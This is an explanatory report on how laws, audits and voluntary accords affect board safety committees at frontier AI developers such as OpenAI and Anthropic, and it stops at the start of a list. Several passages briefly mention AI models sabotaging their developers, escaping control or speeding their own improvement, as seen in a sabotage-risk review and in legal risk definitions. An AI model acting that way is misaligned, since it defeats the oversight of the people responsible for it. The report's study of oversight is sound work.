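# How mandatory external oversight affects board governance at AI developers

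## What do boards, auditors and regulators each do at an AI developer?

A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models might help someone attack computer networks or make a biological weapon, so many developers publish a safety framework, a policy on how they assess and limit severe risks. The board of directors is ultimately responsible for checking that the company follows this policy. Regulators, government evaluators and outside auditors have begun to check too, which may change how closely the board does so.

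Some of this external oversight is mandatory, meaning that a law requires it and can be enforced through a penalty or an order. Much of it is voluntary, as when a developer invites an outside tester or signs a public pledge, and the developer can later withdraw.

### What a board does and what it leaves to management

Anthropic, like many American companies, is incorporated in Delaware. Under the state's *General Corporation Law*, a company's business is "managed by or under the direction of a board of directors". At large companies, full-time executives nearly always run the business from day to day under the board's direction. The directors set priorities, approve the biggest decisions and can replace the chief executive. Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*, the state's plain-language guide, describes the directors' duty as managing the company or overseeing its management, with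 loyalty and care towards the company and its stockholders.

Responsibility for risk is divided the same way. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) sets governance rules for companies listed on it. In the commentary to its *Listed Company Manual*, the chief executive and senior managers are responsible for assessing and managing risk, while a committee of directors must discuss the policies that govern how they do it. A director who followed that division at an AI developer would leave model testing to managers, but would want to know whether the company has a sound way of finding out that a model is dangerous.

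Boards meet only periodically, so they hand detailed work to committees. A board safety committee is a committee of directors that oversees the risks of the company's AI models, whatever its official name. Delaware law sets few conditions for committees. A committee can have just one director, and it may use all the board's powers to the extent that a board resolution or the bylaws (the company's internal rulebook) allow. However, it cannot approve matters that the statute reserves for a stockholder vote, and it cannot change the bylaws. Holding back a model normally involves neither, so a board may lawfully give its safety committee full power to stop a release or only the right to discuss one. Because a committee cannot change the bylaws, it cannot entrench itself. If its powers come from a board resolution, the full board can withdraw them with another.

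An independent director is not an executive and has no material tie to the company beyond the board seat. Under NYSE rules, directors do not qualify as independent if they worked for the company within the past three years, or if they received more than $120,000 from it in any twelve months of that period, not counting directors' fees and certain deferred pay such as pensions. They also do not qualify if they work for a firm that does substantial business with the company. Owning a lot of the company's stock does not in itself disqualify them, because the exchange is concerned with independence from management. An independent director of an AI developer may therefore hold shares that gain from a fast launch, and may know little about machine learning.

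NYSE rules exempt a company from having a majority of independent directors if one person, group or other company holds more than half the votes for directors. Anthropic, which is subject to Nasdaq's rules instead, is using a comparable exemption to seat its president on its nominating committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard on the company's share-sale filing of October 2026.

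### One safety test on its way to a release

As a hypothetical control, a developer's safety framework might require a team to test each new model before it goes on sale, to see whether it gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. If it does, the company would have to add safeguards before selling it.

Companies often use the Institute of Internal Auditors' Three Lines Model to divide responsibility for risk. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) applies it to AI. The staff who build and sell AI models have primary responsibility for the risks. Risk and compliance staff help and challenge them. Internal audit, a team inside the company but independent of management, tests whether the arrangement works and reports to the board. External auditors and regulators are outside the three lines and are more independent of management than any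 employee can be.

| Who | What they see of the weapons test | What they can order |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation team | The questions, the model's raw answers, the failed runs | A repeat of the test; on the release itself, usually a recommendation |
| Executives | The team's summary, the launch schedule, the cost of delay | Release, delay or more safeguards |
| Internal audit | In principle, any record, system or meeting in the company | Nothing about the release; it reports directly to the board |
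| External auditor | Whatever the contract or the law opens to it | Nothing about the release; it can refuse to give a clean opinion |
| Board safety committee | Reports from the people above | Whatever the board has empowered it to order, up to stopping the release |
| Regulator | Whatever the statute entitles it to demand | Whatever the statute provides: documents, corrections, fines or, if legislators went that far, a halt |

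As of early December 2026, no law in force in the United States appears to have required the government to evaluate a model before its release. An American regulator may therefore learn of the weapons test only after the model is on sale.

Internal audit's work on the test would depend on the level of the audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels. In a model-level audit, the team checks whether the test captures what the model can do. In a system-level audit, it checks who could reach the unreleased model, whether the logs would show misuse and whether staff could cut off access in time. In a governance-level audit, it examines the decision rather than the model, including who signed, what they had read and whether anyone overrode a bad result.

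Governance audits are the cheapest kind, and their findings stay current longest, because lines of authority change slowly while new ways of tricking a model keep appearing. But they can miss serious failures in practice. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit bureau Equifax, which suffered a huge data breach in 2017. Investigators found that the company had documented risk registers and incident policies but had not patched known software flaws.

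External auditors saw less of a developer's work when Gomez and colleagues wrote in December 2025. Developers were commissioning research organisations such as METR and Apollo Research to examine particular capabilities of particular models, but there was little evidence that anyone outside was checking a developer's governance or its compliance with its own safety framework. External reviewers may also not see all the relevant evidence. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it worked mainly from the company's responses to a set of detailed assumptions and did not directly inspect most of the sensitive evidence. That was a sensible way to protect secrets, but it left METR dependent on what Anthropic told it.

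### Why directors depend on the people they oversee

A board safety committee has the same problem, but worse. *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen, 2026) lists limited time and information among the basic constraints on any board, because directors serve part-time and rely heavily on what managers present to them. In the weapons example, the committee might receive a single slide reporting that the model passed. The slide could be accurate and still omit that the team ran out of time for the hardest questions.

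The relationship between a board and its executives is what economists call a principal-agent problem. The board (the principal) is responsible for overseeing risk, but the executives (its agents) hold the information and may prefer to share only what is favorable. Under Delaware law, a director is "fully protected" when relying in good faith on reports from officers and employees, or from an outside expert whom the company chose with reasonable care.

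Schuett argues that internal audit can narrow the gap by giving the board a second source of information. The head of internal audit tells directors how far to trust the chief risk officer's report to them on the size of the risks. Auditors could ask why the evaluation team ran some tests and left out others, or sit in while the team interprets the results. They could also check whether the company follows its own framework when doing so harms its business. The frameworks Schuett examined, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all contained commitments to pause if safeguards fell short. A pause is extremely costly, so the people involved have strong incentives to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. An engineer who disagreed and feared dismissal could take the concern to the auditors, who could pass it on to the board.

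Schuett cites OpenAI as a cautionary case. In November 2023, its directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important information. Altman returned, and some of those directors had to leave. Schuett concedes that it is hard to know what, if anything, internal audit would have changed.

Schuett acknowledges other limits of internal audit. It can delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and auditors who found faulty methods might have added weeks or months, though he thinks this delay would have served the public and perhaps OpenAI. Executives can use informal influence to compromise the auditors' independence, so he wants external auditors as well. The benefit also depends on the individual auditors, and few people know both auditing and AI. He thinks companies should manage these problems and set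 up an internal audit function anyway.

That seems reasonable, but the evidence is indirect. The studies he cites from other industries associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but companies that build good audit teams may well be better run in other respects. He also found no frontier developer with an internal audit function to study. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) later gave seven of twelve developers a score of zero for internal audit, and Microsoft scored highest, at 50%. The scores cover only what companies wrote in their frameworks, so a company may have auditors that its framework doesn't mention.

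Some developers would have to do more if they went public. The NYSE requires every listed company to have an internal audit function within a year of listing. The company's audit committee must also meet separately with the internal auditors, the external auditors and management, because people raise different problems when the others are absent. These rules cover risk management and internal controls in general, so they do not guarantee that anyone will audit a developer's tests of whether its models could help someone make biological weapons.

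### Whether directors relax or look harder

If a regulator also starts to examine the same weapons test, the directors might reasonably do less, because officials with legal power to demand documents are already looking and the committee has other business. Directors may also feel safer from lawsuits over their duty to monitor the company. Mondaq's *Does AI Care About Caremark?*, a legal commentary from March 2026, describes rules in other fields as a baseline above which directors can expect not to count as "utter failures". Schuett warns that when several checkers report to a board separately, directors can also suffer "assurance fatigue", and the reports can leave gaps between them.

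But the directors might do more, because a regulator's findings are information that the executives did not select, and a written warning is awkward to ignore, particularly if a fine could follow. Outside rules can also require developers to report information directly to the board. Under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers sign by choice, a signatory must assign responsibility for assessing how it manages severe risks, and must report the results to its board or an equivalent body, as Gomez and colleagues explain.

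The two forms of oversight are substitutes if the first response is stronger, so that more of one leads to less of the other, and complements if the second is stronger, so that more of one leads to more of the other. Crowding out is a fall in a company's own oversight caused by the arrival of external oversight. For example, a committee might cut the time it spends on release tests from 40 hours a year to 25 once a regulator begins testing. The 15-hour drop is crowding out only if the regulator caused it, and it could instead come from the hurry after a rival's launch in the same month.

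Some substitution is good management. Under professional standards, heads of internal audit should coordinate with outside checkers and consider relying on their work. The 15 hours may have duplicated work the regulator now does better. The loss matters when directors give up something the regulator cannot replace, such as the ability to delay a release within a day of a worrying result.

Hours are also only one measure. Four things could weaken, and they need not weaken together.

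The board's structure covers whether a safety committee exists, how many directors sit on it, how many of them are independent and what its written mandate contains. Structure is the easiest aspect of a board for outsiders to observe and for a legislature to prescribe.

A board's effort is what its directors do with its formal structure: how often they meet, what they read, which audits they commission, and whether they follow up on vague answers. Hardly any of this is public, so a law could leave every company with a well-formed committee that has stopped asking questions, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

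A committee's power to stop a release depends on the authority the board has granted it and on the directors' willingness to use that authority. The board can change the committee's task from approving releases to reviewing them without changing its members or meetings.

Finally, a company may make promises that go beyond the law, such as to pause development or to let outsiders review its compliance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave two of the twelve developers, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42, high scores for firm commitments to third-party compliance reviews. Other developers often left external audits to their own discretion. A company can usually withdraw such a promise by publishing a new version of its framework, unless a law has since made it compulsory.

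## How are board safety committees at AI developers set up?

Boards have a lot of freedom to decide who sits on a safety committee, what managers have to bring to it and what it can order. OpenAI and Anthropic have made very different choices, and several other large developers have disclosed little about theirs.

### The main design choices

A board choosing members for its safety committee has to weigh independence against expertise. Suppose an evaluation team finds that a new model gives real help with making a biological weapon, four days before executives plan to release it. A chief executive who sits on the committee would be judging his own launch schedule. Outside directors have less at stake, but they may not know enough about machine learning to tell a serious result from a flaw in the test. The board could recruit AI researchers, but many people with the right knowledge have worked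 for a developer or advise one.

Who can remove these directors also matters. Stockholders normally elect the board, which chooses the members of each committee, so anyone who controls most of the votes can replace directors who block a release. Directors who expect to lose their seats might give way before they are removed. A separate body that appoints directors can protect them from this pressure if stockholders can't easily abolish that body.

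A board's safety committee can act on a test result only if it hears about it in time. The board might require managers to bring the committee every major release, or only those where a model crosses a risk threshold. A threshold saves the directors time, but the people who run the tests then decide, in effect, whether the committee hears about the results. Because both rules apply only to releases, either can miss a model that staff use internally for months before the company releases it.

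Directors who hear about a test result will want to ask their own questions. They might speak to the engineer who ran the test, without her manager present, or pay an outside laboratory to repeat it. If they have no budget and no right to call staff, they have to rely on the executives' summary.

Finally, a committee may be able to advise the full board, delay a release until managers fix a problem, or forbid the release altogether. What happens if the committee does nothing can matter as much as these formal powers. Directors who haven't finished reading will hold up a release that needs the committee's approval, but a release that goes ahead unless they object will launch before they finish.

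### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's safety committee took three forms in its first year and a half. The board created it in May 2024 and gave it 90 days to review the company's safety processes. Initially, it consisted of four directors, including chief executive Sam Altman, and five employees, and could only make recommendations to the full board.

In September 2024, OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent oversight committee and removed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, from it. Its chair was Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, Paul Nakasone, a retired general, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Executives would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models, and the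 committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed.

OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The safety committee belongs to the Foundation. Under terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when a model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Its directors can therefore intervene if they decide that the company's safety framework is too lenient.

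Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, though he may attend the company's meetings as an observer. This makes him more independent of the company's investors than a director with seats on both boards. He also has the technical background to question an evaluation team. But it is hard to tell how he has used the committee's powers. When the Associated Press asked him in November 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release, he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential.

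The arrangement may not last. One critic told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement if its structure made it harder to sell shares to the public at a good price.

Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee in September 2026. He is a prominent researcher in alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and he used to work at OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years, and stressed that these numbers were subjective. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's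 safety practices by joining, and that outsiders should judge developers by behavior and results they can verify.

Christiano's main worry is that AI systems will soon automate AI research and so speed up their own improvement. This would happen inside the company, possibly before any release, so the committee's power to halt releases might come too late. The committee can also review how OpenAI develops its models, but what it would do about a dangerous internal project is much less clear than what it could do about a launch.

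Christiano also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that runs voluntary evaluations of developers' models. His appointment came with announced recusals from some matters where the two roles conflict, but he mentions neither the government role nor the recusals in his own statement.

The overlap is useful because a director who knows how government evaluators work can better judge what their results mean. But it also creates a conflict of interest. Christiano could help the government assess a company he oversees, or oversee that company's response to tests he helped the government design. Recusal removes much of this conflict, but the committee then loses one of its best-qualified members whenever it discusses a government evaluation.

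The committee's work should have mattered most in two decisions OpenAI made that month. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities under its safety framework, and began releasing the model to selected customers on 3 September. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI was shelving the public release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests.

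OpenAI does not appear to have published what the committee did in either case. Its members may have questioned the Astra results for days and set conditions, or heard a short briefing and raised no objection. Executives can hold back a model themselves, so the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra does not show that the committee forbade it. Christiano announced his appointment six days after the Astra release began, so he probably had no part in clearing it as a director.

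### Anthropic's committee, trust and founders

Anthropic's board has a two-member safety and risk committee, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. The members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an Anthropic executive, and Narasimhan has experience deciding whether a risky product is ready for the public. However, neither is an AI researcher, and there is no third member to settle disagreements. Reuters does not describe what the committee can order, and Anthropic declined to comment.

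More is public about who chooses the directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, describes two bodies with control over the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects and removes the "Class T" directors, who make up a majority of the board's authorized seats. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

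Four of the Trust's five seats are filled. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the trustees as Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

These trustees do not run the company and, according to NDTV Profit, cannot directly dismiss its chief executive. If they thought a model was too dangerous to release, they would have to persuade the Class T directors to block the release, or replace those directors and hope the new ones acted. This may give the trustees strong influence over several years, but it is a slow way to deal with a launch that is four days away.

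*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped design the Trust, explains its original rules. The trustees receive advance notice of certain important board actions and can request any information reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, such as to protect customers' confidential information or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, but they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive.

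The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares the seven drafts of Anthropic's filing and finds no founder share in the first one. Anthropic added it later as a single "Class F" share, which carries 50.1% of the vote however many shares the company issues. A majority of the founders decides how to vote it. If they can't reach a majority, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. The arrangement has no fixed end date, but Lichtenberg reports that it lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, adds that Anthropic takes back the share 450 days after that.

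Reports have differed on how Anthropic fills the seventh seat on its board. The cover page of its prospectus describes only directors whom the Trust elects and directors whom stockholders elect, with the founders holding 50.1%, and mentions no seat that the two sides fill together. On a board of seven, the Trust must therefore have at least four seats, and the founders can decide the rest.

The number of directors actually serving can be different. When Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment, it said the Trust's appointees had become a majority of the board, which then had seven members. Those appointees appear to have been Narasimhan, Liddell, Reed Hastings and Jay Kreps. Kreps has reportedly left since. Unless the Trust has replaced him, its appointees are three of the six directors, enough to block a proposal but not to pass one.

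It is less clear whether the founders can override the Trust. They cannot do it through ordinary board elections, because their 50.1% does not apply to the Class T seats. But stockholders may be able to change the rules that give the Trust its seats. Morley and colleagues described a "failsafe" under which a supermajority of stockholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority would grow over time.

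The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's 2026 filing that the founders can overrule the Trust if they act together with employees (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). This is consistent with the filing's cover page, which describes a new class of employee shares that carry votes only on "certain limited matters" but does not list those matters. The founders most likely cannot override the Trust alone but can with enough support from employees, though it is unclear how much they would need.

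The founder share also changes an older objection to the Trust. In June 2026, before the share became publicly known, Fortune described a paper that judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but warned that a supermajority of investors could terminate the Trust. Public shareholders now have at most 49.9% of the general vote. If the founders' share counts in a vote on the Trust, outside investors could not abolish the Trust without the founders' support. The Trust would then depend more on the founders, whom it is supposed to check.

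Those people have a lot of money at stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists shareholdings from the amended prospectus that total about 1.7 billion shares for the seven founders, including some stock options and awards. That is roughly a tenth of the company, or about $20 billion per founder at the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but each founder's remaining stake would still be worth about $4 billion.

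Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' careers support this view, since none of the four current trustees is known mainly for work in AI safety, although Anthropic says the Trust is meant to have expertise in that field. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays a broader criticism that the board and the Trust are weak, opaque and open to investors' influence, and that fundraising and competition drive the company's decisions more than its formal safeguards do.

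In the filing, Anthropic presents founder control as a way to protect its mission from market pressure. It calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*) and warns investors that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests. It says that being able to change the Trust would "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The company adds that its directors would still have to follow its public benefit provisions even if someone who does not share the mission gained control of the Trust's share.

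The founders may well be more willing than ordinary investors to accept a costly delay, so this reply is partly convincing. But it relies on outsiders trusting the founders' judgment, and two of the founders, the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, are also the chief executive and the president whose decisions the board oversees. The public benefit provisions are a weak substitute for the Trust, because directors with a duty to balance several interests can justify many different decisions.

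### Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia

Four other companies do not appear to have disclosed a board committee with a specific power to delay or forbid the release of an AI model: Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind; Meta; SpaceX, which now holds Elon Musk's AI company xAI; and Nvidia, which makes AI chips and also trains models. Alphabet and Meta have made their audit committees responsible for major risks in general. Such a committee might examine tests of whether a model could help someone make weapons, but it also has to deal with accounts, lawsuits and privacy. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which asks for an independent board committee, may lead these companies to disclose more.

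| Company | Board body for model safety | Who chooses the directors | Known power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit Foundation | The Foundation's board chooses its own members | Can require safeguards or halt the release |
| Anthropic | Safety and risk committee with two directors | The Trust elects a majority; the founders can decide the rest | Unclear |
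| Alphabet | No dedicated committee apparent; the audit committee covers major risks | Stockholders, with the two founders holding about half the votes | None apparent |
| Meta | No dedicated committee apparent; the audit committee covers major risks | Stockholders, with Mark Zuckerberg in control | None apparent |
| SpaceX (xAI) | None apparent | Stockholders, with Musk in control | None apparent |
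| Nvidia | None apparent | Stockholders, with one vote per share | None apparent |

Where one person controls the vote, even a well-designed committee would depend on that person tolerating it. The Straits Times gives an example from outside AI safety, in which shareholder activists tried for years to raise child safety as an issue at Meta's annual meetings and the company pushed back. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve those concerns. The activists could not outvote Zuckerberg, though a different voting structure might not have changed Meta's policies.

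Anthropic's founder share spreads this kind of control among seven people, so Dario Amodei cannot use it alone. This differs from Meta and SpaceX, although the seven have worked together closely for years and may rarely disagree on anything important.

### What companies put in writing about their boards

The most systematic comparison of developers' written commitments is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which researchers at the risk-management group SaferAI published in December 2025. They scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, covering how each company identifies, analyzes, reduces and governs risk. They gave reasoning, supporting quotations and suggestions for improvement for each of the 780 scores. They adapted the criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance.

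Overall scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The researchers calculated that a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so impossible standards alone do not explain the low scores.

On board oversight, OpenAI scored 90% and Anthropic 25%, while nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Nvidia were all among the twelve, so at least three of them were in this bottom group. Anthropic scored 75% on a related criterion, having an executive in charge of risk, for which the median was zero. Under its framework, a senior manager seems to have provided the kind of check that OpenAI's framework assigned to directors.

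Like the study's scores for internal audit, these scores cover only what companies wrote. OpenAI's 90% does not measure how hard its committee questioned the results for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's 25% may understate its oversight, since a framework need not repeat the charter's rules about the Trust, and the score came ten months before the prospectus. The researchers list this gap between documents and practice as one of the limits of their study.

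They also scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and the scoring involved subjective judgment. They took their benchmark from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote this study. A company with an unusual but effective arrangement could lose points for not matching the benchmark.

The study also found that most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who made the final decision or who could veto it. If executives released a model over a safety committee's objections, outsiders could not tell from such a framework whether anyone had broken a rule.

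## What does external oversight now require, and how far does it reach the board?

Most of the new rules for frontier developers apply to the company and leave it to decide what its directors do. California and the European Union have rules in force, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government relies on voluntary commitments, although members of Congress have proposed letting it block releases.

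### California's SB 53

SB 53 has applied since January 2026 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates' revenue.

A large developer must publish and comply with a safety framework that addresses catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

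The company must describe how it reviews safeguards and test results when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. It must also describe its approach to "instituting internal governance practices" that ensure it follows its own processes. Either a board safety committee or a committee of executives would fit that description.

A company that writes a board committee into its framework takes on a legal duty, because breaking the framework violates SB 53. If the framework requires the committee to review any model that gives real help with a biological weapon, and executives release one without telling the committee, only California's attorney general could sue for a civil penalty, of up to $1 million per violation. For any developer the law counts as large, $1 million is at most about 0.2% of annual revenue.

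The company could also remove the promise from its framework before the release. It would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it wouldn't need the state's permission. SB 53 therefore gives a cautious lawyer some reason to advise against promising much about the board.

The law mentions directors in only one provision, which covers whistleblowers. A large developer must give employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents an anonymous way to report serious dangers or violations inside the company. It must share these reports, and its responses, with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an employee accuses a director or officer of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share the report with that person.

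This is useful to a board because an engineer who thinks the weapons test was too easy can reach the directors without her manager's approval. But the directors may receive reports only once a quarter, so if she reports her concern four days before a launch, they might not see it until almost three months after the model is on sale. SB 53 also doesn't require them to discuss the reports. The $1 million penalty doesn't appear to cover a company that fails to share the reports, since it applies to a different chapter of the law.

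SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law doesn't require a company to tell its directors about any of this, though a well-run company presumably would.

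California's law does not require anyone outside the company to test a model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules and commitments by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that legislators added a duty to hire an outside evaluator in July 2025 and removed it before the final version. Developers only have to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

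The European Union's AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also designate smaller models. CSIS finds that the European rules cover more models than any American state law and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

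Companies that offer these models in Europe must evaluate them, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office supervises the companies. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, which directors would find much harder to ignore than California's $1 million. The Commission can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

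The Act places these duties on the company. The board becomes involved through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which gives companies a recognized way to show compliance with the Act. A company may decline to sign the Code, but it must then show compliance another way.

Signatories to the code's safety and security chapter must make clear who oversees systemic risk, who manages it and who checks that the arrangements work. They can assign oversight to a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body. They must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money and access to information. These provisions, together with the code's requirement to report to the board on how well the company manages severe risks, come closer than any other rule in force to requiring frontier developers in general to have a board safety committee.

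The code still leaves companies a lot of room. An audit committee that spends most of its time on accounts could qualify, and it doesn't need the power to stop a release. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, so its provisions on boards don't apply to the company. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains those provisions.

### New York, Illinois and the supply of auditors

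Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it closer to SB 53. The act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and, as CSIS notes, to report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers. Penalties will be up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

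The RAISE Act will probably change little for directors. Legislators dropped a requirement for outside evaluation after fierce opposition. CSIS also lists the Act among the few measures without whistleblower protections, so it appears not to require even the quarterly reports to the board that California does.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which passed the state's House by 110 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and became law in early July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes it as closely following the definitions and structure of the California and New York laws, but with compulsory audits and stronger duties on internal whistleblowing. If those duties follow California's model, directors under the Illinois law would also see employees' reports.

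An Illinois law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026).

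Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that a large developer must hire an independent third party each year to audit whether it complies with the law and to assess its internal controls for doing so. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety and follow generally accepted auditing standards. The law also sets rules for the auditor's access and for publishing results. The audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

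Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from relying on developers' own documents to having someone else verify them. That is a real change, but the auditor will verify compliance, not decide whether a model is safe. For example, a framework might require extra safeguards only if a model can guide a complete beginner through every step of making a weapon. If the company applied this rule, and a board committee reviewed the result where the framework required it, the company could pass the audit even if the rule was far too lenient.

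An annual audit also happens too late to guide most release decisions. For example, the auditor might examine the weapons test eight months after the launch. If the report reaches the directors, they could use the findings to fix the company's controls before the next model. None of the main provisions in LegiScan's summary is specifically about directors.

Michigan may follow Illinois. Its H.B. 4668 contains a similar audit requirement, but CSIS describes the bill as far from final approval and notes that the requirement could still be dropped, as happened in California.

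Two California measures deal mainly with those who would audit or certify AI developers. AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enroll with a state agency and follow rules on independence and conduct. SB 813, in its original 2025 form, would let the state designate private organizations to certify developers, and would give certified developers some protection against lawsuits over harm. Neither appears to bind any frontier developer yet. If SB 813's protection took effect in that form, directors would have a reason to make sure their company kept its certification.

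The case for these fairly loose state laws is that detailed rules would go out of date. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a conservative think tank's review of the three states' laws, argues for starting with compulsory disclosure because AI develops too quickly for lawmakers to prescribe each safeguard. This is plausible for technical tests but less convincing as a reason to say nothing about boards, since rules on who may stop a release would go out of date much more slowly.

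### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, created a voluntary system for the government to review AI models before release. He had revoked President Biden's order on AI 17 months earlier (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). Attitudes in Washington had changed in spring 2026 because Anthropic's Mythos model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own.

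The order requires agencies to design a framework in which developers can give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before other trusted partners see them. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the order rules out using this framework for mandatory licensing or preclearance. A developer can therefore decline to take part without penalty, and the order does not appear to give the developer's directors any role in that choice.

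In practice, the leading developers let the government test their models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which Christiano advises, has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CSIS. A worrying test result could be very useful to a board safety committee, but a company can choose whether to show it to the directors.

The government does have older powers it can use on AI models. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, it issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Such a directive can override a company's decision about who can use a model, whatever its board thinks.

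### The White House accord

None of the state laws appears to require a board safety committee, but the White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for one. Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed this short document on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers of controls:

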